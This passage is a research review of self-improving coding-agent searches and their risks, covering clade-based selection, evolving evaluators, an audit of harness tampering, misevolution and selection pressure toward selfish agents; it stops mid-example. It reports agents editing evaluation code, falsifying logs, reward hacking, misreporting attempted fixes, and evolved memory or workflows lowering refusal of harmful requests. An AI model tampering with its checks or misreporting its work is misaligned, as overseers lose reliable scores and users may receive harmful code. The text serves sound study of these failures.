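Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, challenge the Darwin Gödel Machine's assumption that better coding agents are also better at modifying themselves. A high-scoring agent may have descendants that never improve, while a weaker agent's descendants do. Their system, first released in 2025, therefore values an agent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

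The clade metaproductivity (CMP) of an agent *a* is the score that the best member of its clade can be expected to have when the search ends:

CMP(*a*) = E[max *U*(*a′*)], taken over every *a′* in the final clade of *a*,

where *U* is the share of tasks an agent solves. Nobody can know this in advance, so the system estimates it from the tests it has already run:

estimate = tests passed by the whole clade / tests attempted by the whole clade.

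Suppose two agents, X and Y, have each attempted 60 tasks and have two children each, and every child has attempted 40.

| Agent | Its own passes | Its children's passes | Own score | Clade estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30 of 60 | 22 of 80 | 50% | 52/140 = 37% |
| Y | 18 of 60 | 50 of 80 | 30% | 68/140 = 49% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine would choose X about four times as often as Y, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine would be more likely to choose Y. But if each of Y's children passed 25 of its 40 tests, each has an estimate of 62.5%, because a childless agent is the only member of its clade. The search would therefore usually build on one of them before returning to Y.

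The definition concerns the best future descendant, but the estimate averages over current descendants. To narrow this gap, the system runs more tests on agents that are doing well, which gives them more weight in the average.

It chooses parents by Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing exploration against exploitation. For each agent, it draws a random number from a distribution centred near the clade estimate, and the agent with the highest number becomes the parent. The distribution is wide when a clade has had few tests, which gives agents from these clades a chance of being chosen. All the distributions narrow as the budget runs out.

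The system also separates testing from reproduction. At each step it either creates a new agent or tests an existing one on one more task. It creates an agent whenever the total number of tests, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents, so 800 tests allow about 55 agents. An agent that fails its first few tasks no longer uses a whole batch of tests.

Wang and colleagues prove that anyone who knew the true CMP of every agent could reproduce the decisions of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof makes four main assumptions:

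- Only the score of the final agent matters.
- An agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when it attempts the task or on what happened before.
- Searching for proofs costs nothing.
- Each self-modification uses one unit of a known budget.

In this setting, the Gödel machine chooses only between a parent and its new child and cannot return to an older agent, so the value of each choice is exactly its CMP. These assumptions remove much of what made the original problem hard, since Schmidhuber's machine had to weigh the time it spent on proofs against the rewards it could have earned in that time. The theorem also doesn't guarantee anything about a search that uses an estimate of CMP.

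### How well scores predict descendants

After each search, Wang and colleagues compared the value its selection rule gave each agent with the highest score among that agent's descendants. They excluded the agent's own tests and the branch with its best descendant from the clade estimate, so that the estimate did not include the score it was meant to predict. The weighted correlations count predictions based on more tests more heavily.

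| Predictor | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score, in SICA's search | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Own score, in the Darwin Gödel Machine's search | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Clade estimate, in the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

An agent's own score therefore accounts for at most a fifth of the variation in how well its best descendant did. The clade estimate predicts better, although its unweighted lead on SWE-bench is small. The two predictors also come from different searches with different family trees, so applying both to the same tree would be a fairer comparison.

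The three systems then searched from the same starting agent with a budget of 800 tests:

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks (%) | CPU-hours | Polyglot (%) | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0 | – | 20.3 | – |
| SICA | 50.0 | did not finish | 25.4 | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3 | 1,231 | 27.1 | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7 | 517 | 30.5 | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved two more tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine on each benchmark, with no margin of error reported. Its saving in computing time is much larger, but much of that probably comes from running edits and tests in parallel. The new system changed parent selection, the testing schedule and parallel execution all at once, so it is unclear from the results how much the clade estimate contributed.

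A longer search gives better evidence that the evolved scaffolds are useful. With 8,000 tests on the full SWE-bench Verified, an agent using GPT-5 mini improved from 53.2% to 61.4%. It also scored 40.1% on tasks the search had never used from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite. Its ancestor scored 34.8% on those tasks, and SWE-agent, a leading human-designed scaffold, scored 39.6% with the same model.

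Wang and colleagues also describe an evolved agent that makes several modifications within a single step, and suggest viewing it as "self-motivated". That is a strong term for a loop that tries again when tests fail. One routine in the code they print produces a message saying it attempted to fix an error when it has only described a possible fix.

Clade selection gives an agent's editing skill more influence over how many offspring it gets. Good children raise their parent's chance of selection and bad ones lower it, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine penalises a parent for every child, good or bad. However, a descendant that hacked the evaluator would also inflate the estimates for all its ancestors.

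### Hyperagents: making the editing procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed prompt to o1 suits only coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes that prompt. A hyperagent is one program that contains a task agent, which attempts the benchmark, and a meta agent, which edits the program. Because the meta agent is part of the program it edits, it can change how it makes later edits. The first meta agent has a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the codebase.

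The change matters most outside coding. Getting better at judging research papers does not make an agent better at editing code, so the Darwin Gödel Machine's assumption about coding skill does not apply there.

Agents can rewrite their prompts, tools, memory and control flow, and change how many model calls they make. The evaluator, the tasks, the foundation model and the number of iterations stay fixed. Parent selection is also fixed in the main experiments, and uses nearly the same formula as the Darwin Gödel Machine. The main difference is that an agent's score factor equals one half when its score matches the average of the three best agents, rather than when its score is 0.5. The formula can therefore still separate strong agents from weak ones when nearly all of them score above 0.5, or nearly all score below it.

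Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and report medians. On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain about as large as the original system's. They were also tested in two new domains, paper review and robotics. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper. In robotics, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements during training. The search used a walking task, and the final test required a reward function that makes the robot raise its body as high as possible.

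| Version | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Meta agent fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with prompts customised by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

Hyperagents did significantly better than every version except the hand-customised one, where the difference could be due to chance. They can therefore do some of the work of adapting a search to a new domain, but they haven't been shown to do it better than a person.

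The zero scores exaggerate some of the differences. The starting agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the improvement was learning to submit answers correctly. The version without an archive is also a weak baseline, for the same reason as in the original ablations.

A transfer experiment gives stronger evidence that the meta agents improved. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents from the paper and robotics searches and gave them a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The meta agents stayed fixed while they produced new task agents for 50 iterations:

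| What the researchers transferred | Improvement in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

The evolved meta agents had acquired a record of each generation's performance and a memory file of what earlier edits had achieved. These tools can help with almost any task, which would explain why they transferred. Transfer seems mostly to have given the agents a faster start. When the meta agents could keep evolving for 200 iterations, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and the original starting agent reached 0.610, but the difference was not significant. Progress also levelled off within a few hundred iterations, so the experiments don't demonstrate the self-accelerating improvement that motivates the work.

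### When agents choose the parents

In one additional experiment, Zhang and colleagues did let the agents edit parent selection. The search began with random selection, and the newest agent in the archive applied its own version of the rule to the whole archive. The average score over paper review and robotics was 0.428 with random selection throughout, 0.491 with the editable rule, and 0.532 with the usual handwritten formula. None of these differences was significant.

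In all five runs, the agents soon replaced random choice with variants of upper confidence bound selection, a standard method which adds a bonus for agents with few children. Later versions added bonuses for diversity, recent agents and top performers, and some explored more when progress stalled.

Making the meta agent editable affects the number of successors indirectly, since better edits produce children with better scores. Editable parent selection affects it directly. It also creates a new way for a rule to persist. The child of the chosen parent normally becomes the next agent to choose, and unless it has edited the rule, it uses the one it inherited. A rule that favoured its own lineage would therefore tend to stay in control, while a rule that chose a parent from another lineage would hand control to that lineage's rule. Zhang and colleagues report no rule written to favour its own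 lineage. (The bonus for recent agents would have helped whichever agent was applying it, but recency is also an ordinary thing for a search to reward.)

Hyperagents kept the evaluator and parent selection fixed in its main experiments, partly for safety and to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation. The agents ran in sandboxes with limits on time, memory and network access, and the researchers published the logs. They hid the test tasks from the agents, but acknowledge that this does not stop agents from gaming the training score. They also warn that self-modifying systems may change faster than people can audit them, and recommend varied evaluations that developers refresh regularly. Fixing the evaluator did not rule out tampering, which researchers have found in Hyperagents runs.

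### Mendel Gödel Machine: comparing failures before editing

A single failed task may reveal a real weakness in an agent or just an oddity of that task. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, keep the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents but give the editing agent more evidence. Their system can make a child in three ways:

- Clonal mutation uses one agent's log of one failed task, as before.
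- Reaction-norm mutation uses the same agent's logs of two tasks, at least one of which it failed, and asks for a change that addresses the pattern.
- Cross-lineage hybridization uses the logs of agents from two lineages that attempted the same task. If only one of them succeeded, the other edits its own code with the successful log as a guide. The system does not copy code between them.

Hybridization requires agents that have attempted the same tasks, so the system is more likely to assign tasks that some agent has already failed. It compares these agents using existing logs, without running extra tests.

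Suppose one failed task depends on parts 1, 2, 3 and 4 of a scaffold, and another depends on parts 3, 4, 5 and 6. If a single defect caused both failures, it must be in part 3 or 4, so comparing the failures narrows the search from four parts to two. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result in a simplified model where each part is either right or wrong. The proof assumes the comparison is sound. If the two failures had different causes, checking only the shared parts could miss both.

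They compared the system with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, using the same small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and a budget of 200 tests:

| Version | SWE-bench, 60 tasks (%) | Polyglot, 60 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 68.3 | 50.8 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 73.3 | 77.9 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 78.3 | 93.2 |
| Without reaction-norm mutation | – | 79.7 |
| Without hybridization | – | 74.6 |

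The SWE-bench lead is only three tasks, but the Polyglot lead is large, and some of the improvement carried over to other benchmarks. On a subset of SWE-bench Pro, the agent evolved on Polyglot scored 26.7%, compared with 16.7% for the starting agent and 13.3% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran few independent searches, so it is unclear how much these results would vary.

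With hybridization, an agent's log can guide edits in another lineage without adding descendants to the agent's own. If the search selects a successful agent as the parent and then pairs it with one that failed, the failing agent makes the edit and the child joins the failing agent's lineage. A useful habit can therefore spread between lineages, and so could a shortcut that fools the evaluator.

### Red Queen Gödel Machine: evaluators that evolve

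The first three systems all depend on a fixed evaluator, which is a problem for tasks such as writing a research paper, where no automatic test exists. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (RQGM; Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluators evolve alongside the agents they score. The name comes from a biological hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

Each entry in its archive is a workspace that holds task agents, evaluators and a meta agent that can edit all of them. A paper-writing workspace, for example, contains both a writer and a reviewer. The search runs in epochs:

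1. One reviewer is frozen and grades the papers of every writer in the archive.
2. Other reviewers in the archive evolve as challengers. The system scores them on an anchor, a fixed set of real papers with known accept or reject decisions.
3. At the end of the epoch, the best challenger replaces the frozen reviewer if it did better on the anchor.
4. The system erases every score that depended on the old reviewer, and regrades old papers only when the search needs them.

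Without the erasure, an agent could keep an advantage it gained from a more lenient reviewer. When Iacob and colleagues left out the erasure, the ranking of agents barely changed after a reviewer was replaced. The anchor also limits how much worse a new reviewer can be. If every reviewer's measured accuracy is within 2 percentage points of its true accuracy on the anchor task, a replacement can be at most 4 points less accurate than its predecessor. Only the code that runs the search and records the scores is off limits to the agents. Parent selection still uses clade metaproductivity.

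On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, RQGM added an evolving code reviewer to the benchmark's own tests. Its best agent passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a baseline that combined the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search with editable meta agents and fixed evaluators. Both used GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. The evolved agents' published DeepSWE scores are all multiples of 1/28, so if the held-out set had 28 tasks, RQGM's agent passed two more than the baseline. On Polyglot, RQGM scored 71.7% and the baseline scored 69.9%.

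In paper writing, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers from RQGM's best writer and 21.8% of the baseline's. One of the four was RQGM's own reviewer, but without it the rates were still about 44% and 26%. With a search budget similar to the baseline's, RQGM's writer reached 38.8% with the full panel. No human read these papers, so the result is evidence that the writers got better at satisfying AI reviewers, but not necessarily at writing papers.

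On Olympiad proofs, RQGM's best agent averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 3.73 for the baseline and 4.07 for a human-designed system. Without RQGM's own grader on the panel, the agent scored 4.03, roughly tied with the human-designed system at 4.08.

The experiments also showed that the baseline's reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones, a bias that fixed evaluation would have left in place. To correct it, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that each replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates and agreed with 80% of the real decisions, fewer than the baseline's reviewer. Every paper in the collection counts as one that should be rejected, so the method would also penalise a reviewer for accepting a good one.

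Of the four systems in their main experiments, RQGM gives agents' behaviour the most direct influence over selection. A workspace gets offspring partly based on how well its evaluator does on the anchor, and a promoted evaluator then helps decide how many offspring every other workspace gets. If a reviewer favoured the style of writers from its own lineage, that lineage would gain. The anchor would block such a reviewer only if the preference made it less accurate on the labelled papers. In DeepSWE, 83% of the accepted edits changed code that the coder and reviewer shared, so an agent and an evaluator from the same lineage could easily acquire the same blind spot.

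## How often self-modifying agents corrupt their own evaluation

Researchers caught node 114 by reading its code, but one case is weak evidence of how common such edits are. Wang and colleagues tried to measure their frequency in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*. They gave a language model the code changes from published runs of five systems and had it flag every edit it judged to be tampering.

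### What counts as a finding

The audit examines one iteration at a time. The auditor receives every edit from that iteration along with the original files, because tampering can be a line or two inside a large and mostly useful change. One iteration can produce several findings.

Each finding has two labels. One gives the place in the loop where the fault lies: execution, evaluation, selection, recording, or propagation, which means passing code, records or memory on to later iterations. The other gives the obligation that the edit breaks. There are seven, listed here with invented examples:

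| Obligation | Example of a breach |
|---|---|
| A score measures what it claims to measure | A test of correctness gives credit for speed |
| Records match what happened | A log lists a failed test as passed |
| The prescribed procedure takes place | The agent skips a required check |
| Code stays within its permissions | The agent reads data it should not see |
| Protected files keep their contents | An edit changes a file that was meant to stay fixed |
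| Results carry the right source | One agent's result appears under another's name |
| Nothing required is missing | An average leaves out the tasks that crashed |

Wang and colleagues describe tampering as a change that raises measured performance without a matching gain in ability, but their two labels cover more than that. Neither label depends on whether the score rose or what the model intended, so an ordinary programming mistake, such as leaving crashed tasks out of an average, can qualify.

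### The published rates

The auditor was GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models that Wang and colleagues tested.

| System | What the search or agent changes | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Total findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Agents that a fixed agent designs | 84.6% | 1.12 | 145 |
| Hyperagents | Self-modifying agents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 425 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Self-modifying agents | 63.1% | 1.18 | 166 |
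| ScientistOne | Files and settings of research tasks | 29.6% | 0.31 | 17 |
| AFlow | Workflows for solving tasks, written as code | 18.3% | 0.18 | 21 |

The highest and lowest rates both come from systems whose candidates do not write their own successors, so self-modification alone can't explain the differences. Wang and colleagues included ScientistOne, an automated research system that does not evolve a scaffold, as a boundary case.

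The audit covered only the main runs from each system's original paper. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, 166 findings at 1.18 per iteration imply about 141 iterations, somewhat fewer than the 160 in its two main runs. That total is too small to also include the 150-iteration search on hallucination, so the findings probably don't include node 114 from that search.

### How far to trust the auditor

No collection of real changes with verified labels existed, so Wang and colleagues made test cases. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, a more expensive model from the same family as Luna, insert pairs of edits into real changes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and AFlow. The two edits in a pair were in the same place and appeared to serve the same purpose, but only one broke an obligation.

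When given the lines to judge, Luna was right 89.6% of the time. In the real audit, it had to find the lines itself. When tested that way on the planted cases, it found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits.

An error rate of 6.3% sounds small beside a finding rate of 63.1%, but it applies to single edits, while the finding rate applies to whole iterations. If an iteration contains *n* harmless edits, and Luna wrongly flags each one independently with probability *f*, then

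P(at least one false finding) = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

With *f* = 0.063, the chance of at least one false alarm is 28% over five harmless edits, 48% over ten and 73% over twenty. False alarms could therefore account for a large part of the published rates, though probably less than these figures suggest, because the harmless edits in the test were designed to look like tampering and most real edits are not. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, which lowers the published rates. Some of the differences between systems may reflect how much code each one changes per iteration.

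The measured rate of tampering also depends on which model does the auditing. On the same test, Gemini 3.7 Flash found 24.8% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the harmless edits, while Claude Opus 5 found 84.2% and wrongly flagged 9.4%. Wang and colleagues chose Luna largely for its price, since the test cost $7.90 with Luna and $244 with Sol. The published rates come from Luna alone. Sol and Luna may also treat similar edits as tampering, which would make the planted cases easier for Luna to detect than real ones.

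Human reviewers checked some of the planted cases and a sample of Luna's real predictions, but the main paper doesn't report the sample's size or how often the reviewers agreed with Luna. The agreement rate would be the most useful number in the study. Without it, 63.1% is best read as the share of iterations in which a fairly good automated detector flagged something worth checking.

### Differences between the systems

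In Hyperagents, 59% of the findings concerned evaluation, and half involved a failure to follow a prescribed procedure. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, 30% concerned recording. Findings were most common in execution for both ADAS (42%) and ScientistOne (41%). In AFlow, 48% of the findings involved results with the wrong source, but that is only about ten findings.

These labels are less reliable than the findings. When Luna detected planted tampering, it labeled the place in the loop correctly only about 54% of the time and the obligation correctly about 61% of the time.

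The figure for Hyperagents is also surprising, because the benchmark evaluator was fixed in its main experiments. The likely explanation is that scaffolds contain their own evaluation code. For example, the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent tests several solutions and picks one. A fault in that code could make the agent perform worse without falsifying the score used for selection, so a finding under "evaluation" does not prove that a benchmark result is false.

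### Persistence in the best agent's lineage

For each iteration, Wang and colleagues identified the best agent so far, traced its ancestors, and counted the findings from that lineage that were still active. By the end of the runs, the best agents had an average of 5.2 active findings in Hyperagents, 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine, 1.0 in ScientistOne and 0.3 in AFlow. The released ADAS files lacked the information needed to reconstruct lineages.

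In Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings from the first ten iterations were still active in the final agent after 80 to 100 iterations. AFlow and ScientistOne ran for at most 20 iterations, so they had less time to accumulate anything.

These edits could have persisted without selection favouring them. At the average of 1.18 findings per iteration, the six edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine's winning SWE-bench lineage would add about seven findings, twice the 3.5 that the best agents carried. The comparison is rough, since 3.5 is an average over runs and the Polyglot lineage may have had a different length. Still, it fits a simpler explanation in which child agents inherit whatever is not removed. Counting findings in randomly chosen lineages of the same length would be a better test.

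### The Darwin Gödel Machine's own safety report

Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in their Darwin Gödel Machine agents, which is compatible with a finding rate of 63.1%. An edit that leaves crashed tasks out of a log breaks one of the seven obligations, but it isn't malicious, and it harms nobody if the agent runs in a sandbox and is never deployed. The two reports would conflict only if some of the flagged edits turned out to have done harm or had a malicious purpose.

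The findings don't overturn the benchmark results, since the SWE-bench scores came from hidden tests and the gains carried over to Polyglot. It is not entirely clear what the agents could edit. The paper's safety section limits self-modification to the agent's own code, but its ethics statement also includes "evaluation harnesses" without specifying which parts.

Zhang and colleagues also warned that if a benchmark fails to capture a property such as safety, self-improvement could amplify misalignment over successive generations. Luna's audit could not test this because it examined code changes, not the resulting agents' behavior.

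### Misevolution

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested the behaviour of agents that changed their workflow, memory, tools or model weights. They looked for "misevolution", their term for self-improvement that leads to unintended and undesirable outcomes.

The workflow experiment is the closest to archive-based search. AFlow spent 20 iterations improving a workflow for short programming problems while the model stayed frozen. The best workflow then refused 5.6% of the requests for harmful code in RedCode-Gen, compared with 36.3% for the starting workflow. The new workflow looked innocuous because it only generated three answers and combined them. But the combining step could favour the most detailed answer, which may be the most dangerous one when the request is harmful.

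AFlow had the lowest finding rate in the tampering audit, so a search can produce a less safe system even when it leaves its evaluation mostly intact. The evidence comes from one evolved workflow, though, and adding the same three-answer step by hand might have caused the same loss of safety.

Memory had a larger effect. A coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on SWE-bench Verified and summarised its experience as strategies. With those strategies in its context, its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the success rate of harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

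In a separate memory experiment on reward hacking after deployment, Shao and colleagues gave seven models records of earlier actions and the ratings they had earned. In more than 60% of cases, leading models repeated actions that had earned high ratings but went against the interests of the user or the business, such as offering refunds that nobody had requested. Without the records, none of the models did this. The researchers wrote the records by hand, so the result shows that models are susceptible to such patterns but not how often real experience would contain them. In a simulation of 100 customer interactions, an agent behaved well until it received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund, after which its behaviour suddenly got worse.

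The tool experiment gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the first task invited the model to write a tool, and the second tested whether it used the tool safely. On average, the models failed 65.5% of these safety tests. A model that writes insecure code would do so without any self-improvement, so this is weaker evidence about evolution than the before-and-after comparisons.

The models that trained on tasks they generated also became less safe, and the decline was gradual in the runs that Shao and colleagues followed over 200 training steps. That result does not carry over to the Darwin Gödel Machine because its models are frozen.

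### Whether failures build up over generations

An archive can preserve a failure even after tests have exposed it. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) studied programs that check whether an action is permitted. Language models edited the programs to make them cheaper to run, and the search used the Darwin Gödel Machine's code to choose parents and update the archive. One way to save money was to reuse an earlier permission instead of checking again.

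After eight iterations, the researchers changed the rules so that a permission could lapse without the stored copy changing. In 22 of 48 searches, the program with the best recorded score was still unsafe at iteration 100, although each of those archives contained a correct alternative. The unsafe programs had kept their high scores from before the change. When the researchers ranked all 48 archives by current tests, they got a correct program from each, but six of these programs failed a separate set of tests. The Red Queen Gödel Machine erases old scores for a similar reason. The models that edited the programs stayed the same, so the failure did not require self-modification.

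Agents that write their own tests can also misjudge their performance without trying to cheat, because the tests can share the program's mistakes. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, had models repeatedly rewrite both a game-playing program and its tests. GPT-5.5's program for Pong lost by the maximum 21 points but scored full marks on its own tests. The researchers then added a hidden check that rejected any version clearly worse than the current one. In Breakout, this raised GPT-5.5's average score from 7.4 to 15.2, though the three runs varied widely.

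Some failures get corrected. *HarnessX* (2026), a paper on a system for evolving scaffolds, reports an edit that passed the acceptance rule and raised accuracy on one benchmark from 74.8% to 79.6%. The system identified the edit as reward hacking and mitigated the problem within two rounds.

Reward hacking can decline during a search. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) evolved a research agent over 100 versions, selecting versions by scores that the agent could not see. On the kernel test that Zhao and colleagues had developed, reward hacking fell from 55% for the first agent to 39% for a later one and 32% for the last. That is a drop from 21 to 12 of the 38 cases, in a single lineage. The researchers work at Weco AI, which develops such agents. A separate agent built by people wrote the new versions, so this was not strictly self-modification.

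The last agent in that lineage also contained a small patch to one task's evaluation. The scoring script crashed whenever a single test failed, and the patch kept the other tests running. Srikanth and colleagues present this as a repair, which seems fair. But it changed how the agent's work was scored, probably in the agent's favour, so an auditor that ignored intent might well have flagged it.

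## Whether selection among agents differs from selection among programs

Edits that corrupt an evaluation can appear without self-modification, as the tampering audit found in ADAS. But self-modification might change what selection favours. Natural selection gave animals a strong tendency to protect themselves and their young, and some researchers expect evolving AI agents to acquire a similar tendency. Nobody expects this tendency in a packing function, although the same loop of variation, testing and selection can produce both agents and packing functions.

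### Lewontin's three conditions

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition between companies and between militaries will expose AI agents to natural selection. Because natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, the paper concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish. It calls behaviour selfish if it helps an organism spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the organism intends this. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner. A male that cared for every cub would leave fewer offspring, so a gene for that behaviour would soon die out.

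To show that natural selection applies to AI at all, Hendrycks uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

1. Variation: individuals differ from each other.
2. Inheritance: later individuals resemble the earlier ones they came from.
3. Differing reproduction: some variants leave more successors than others.

The parcel functions A, B and C already meet all three conditions, because they differ in how they sort, C keeps most of B's code, and FunSearch's rule would give C most of the offspring. AlphaEvolve's programs and the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents meet the conditions in the same way.

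Model merging with CMA-ES is a borderline case, because the algorithm draws every recipe from a shared distribution and no recipe has a parent. It meets Hendrycks's version of the conditions, which requires only that later candidates resemble earlier ones. It arguably does not meet Lewontin's 1970 version, which Boudry and Friederich quote when criticizing Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*. That version requires a correlation between parents and offspring in how much each contributes to future generations. CycleQD and M2N2, which merge identifiable parents, meet both versions.

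A search over packing functions meets Lewontin's conditions, so we can't use them to decide whether selecting agents differs from selecting programs. Boudry and Friederich make a similar objection to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development may satisfy the conditions, but consider them a minimal definition that is little help in predicting what kind of creature will evolve.

They prefer a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Its dimensions include how faithfully offspring copy their parents, how smoothly success changes with small variations, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than on accident. Populations that score high on all of these are paradigm cases of natural selection. Others are marginal, such as empires, which grow at different rates but don't clearly reproduce.

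By these standards, the Darwin Gödel Machine is a mixed case. Each child starts as a full copy of one parent's code and inherits from no other agent. In this respect it resembles an animal more than a FunSearch function does, because the model writes each new FunSearch function after seeing two earlier ones. But an agent's success doesn't change smoothly as its code changes. In the SWE-bench run, a single round of editing left nearly half of the children unable to edit code.

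The changes are also directed, because o1 reads the record of a failure and chooses an improvement. Boudry and Friederich regard such direction by an intelligent agent as the most important difference between paradigm Darwinian evolution and the likely evolution of AI. They also argue that large redesigns make evolution less Darwinian, whether human engineers or self-improving systems carry them out.

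### How the searches compare

| System | What offspring inherit | What makes the offspring | What sets the number of offspring | How a candidate can affect its reproduction other than by its score | What the search removes | What stays frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | Lines and ideas from two earlier programs | A language model | Score | Shorter programs have an advantage | Programs on the weaker islands | Model, skeleton, evaluator, selection rule |
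| AlphaEvolve | The parent's code, apart from the edited lines | Language models | Scores and place in the database | An unusual program may keep a place that a common one would lose | Probably programs that a better one displaces | Models, evaluator, code outside the marked blocks |
| Model merging with CMA-ES | Mixing proportions or a layer path, through a shared distribution | CMA-ES and fixed merging formulas | Rank within the batch | It can't | Every recipe, after one use | Source models, merging formulas |
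| Darwin Gödel Machine | The parent's scaffold, apart from its edits | The parent, following an issue that o1 wrote | Score and number of working children | Its editing affects whether its children work and how well they score | Children that can't edit code, but nothing once archived | Model weights, evaluator, selection rule |
| Hyperagents | The parent's scaffold, including its editing procedure | The parent | Score and number of working children | As above, and it also chooses what to edit | Nothing once archived | Model weights, evaluator and, in the main experiments, selection rule |

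A FunSearch function can gain offspring because it is short, but it takes no action to cause this. A candidate can act on its own offspring only in the last two systems.

Model merging selects among different model weights, and the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents let agents make their own successors, but no system in the table does both. This matters because many of a model's dispositions are in its weights.

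### When the parent makes its child

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the same models write the edits for every parent. A model may tend to make a particular mistake, such as restoring lines that an earlier edit removed, but this tendency affects all lineages, and programs can't inherit better or worse versions of it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the parent's tools, prompts and workflow affect how it edits, and the child inherits them. Lineages can therefore differ in how well they produce new agents, and selection can act on that difference.

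A parent's traits can affect whether its child works, how well the child scores, and which of those traits the child keeps. For example, if an agent's prompts described one part of its scaffold as essential, the agent might leave that part unchanged whenever it edited itself. Its descendants might do the same, even if the part was useless.

Programs may also influence how they are edited, though more weakly than agents do. A comment that reads "do not change this function" could lead a language model to keep both the function and the comment. Text in an agent's code can influence the editor in the same way, but that code also supplies the tools and workflow used for editing.

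The difference between one parent and another as editors is limited, though, because only their scaffolds differ and o1 decides which improvement to attempt.

The nearest existing test of this difference is the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the first agent makes every edit. In the pseudocode that Zhang and colleagues give, it differs from the full system in one line. Where *p* is the selected parent, *c* is the child and *g*₀ is the first agent, the full system uses

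*c* ← *p*.modify(*p*),

and the altered version uses

*c* ← *g*₀.modify(*p*).

Whether or not evolved agents do the editing, the search chooses the parent *p* by the same rule, and the child is an edited copy of *p*. Comparing the two cases therefore isolates the effect of using evolved editors. With them, the best SWE-bench score was 11 points higher, and about half of the children could edit code, compared with a third without them.

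If every child were an independent trial, chance would produce so large a gap in working children less than 2% of the time. But children of the same editor are not independent, and each version was run only once. Agents in the version without an archive also edited themselves, yet only about a third of their children worked. So self-editing alone didn't produce more working agents, perhaps because that version could not go back to a better editor after a bad change.

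Even a clear result would measure capability, not self-interest. The designers wanted high scores and working children, and an agent that is good at editing will produce more of both whatever else it tends to do. If an agent favoured its own lineage at the expense of the search, the final score might fall or stay the same, and comparing final scores wouldn't show the cause. To detect self-interest, researchers would have to track a particular trait and find out whether it spreads and why.

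### Separating selection from introduction

A trait can become more common because its carriers have more offspring or because edits keep introducing it. The Price equation separates these two causes. Hendrycks cites it in support of Lewontin's conditions, and notes that it makes no reference to genetics or biology. For a population of parents and their offspring, it is

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*wᵢ*, *zᵢ*) + E(*wᵢ* Δ*zᵢ*).

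Here *zᵢ* is the value of the trait in parent *i*, *wᵢ* is its number of offspring, and Δ*zᵢ* is the average value in its offspring minus its own value. A bar marks an average over all parents, and Δ*z̄* is the change in the average trait value from parents to offspring. The covariance, Cov, is positive if parents with more of the trait have more offspring, so the first term measures change due to selection. The second term is the average change that arises in making the offspring, weighted by each parent's number of offspring.

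Suppose the trait is keeping a memory file, and only one of four agents has it:

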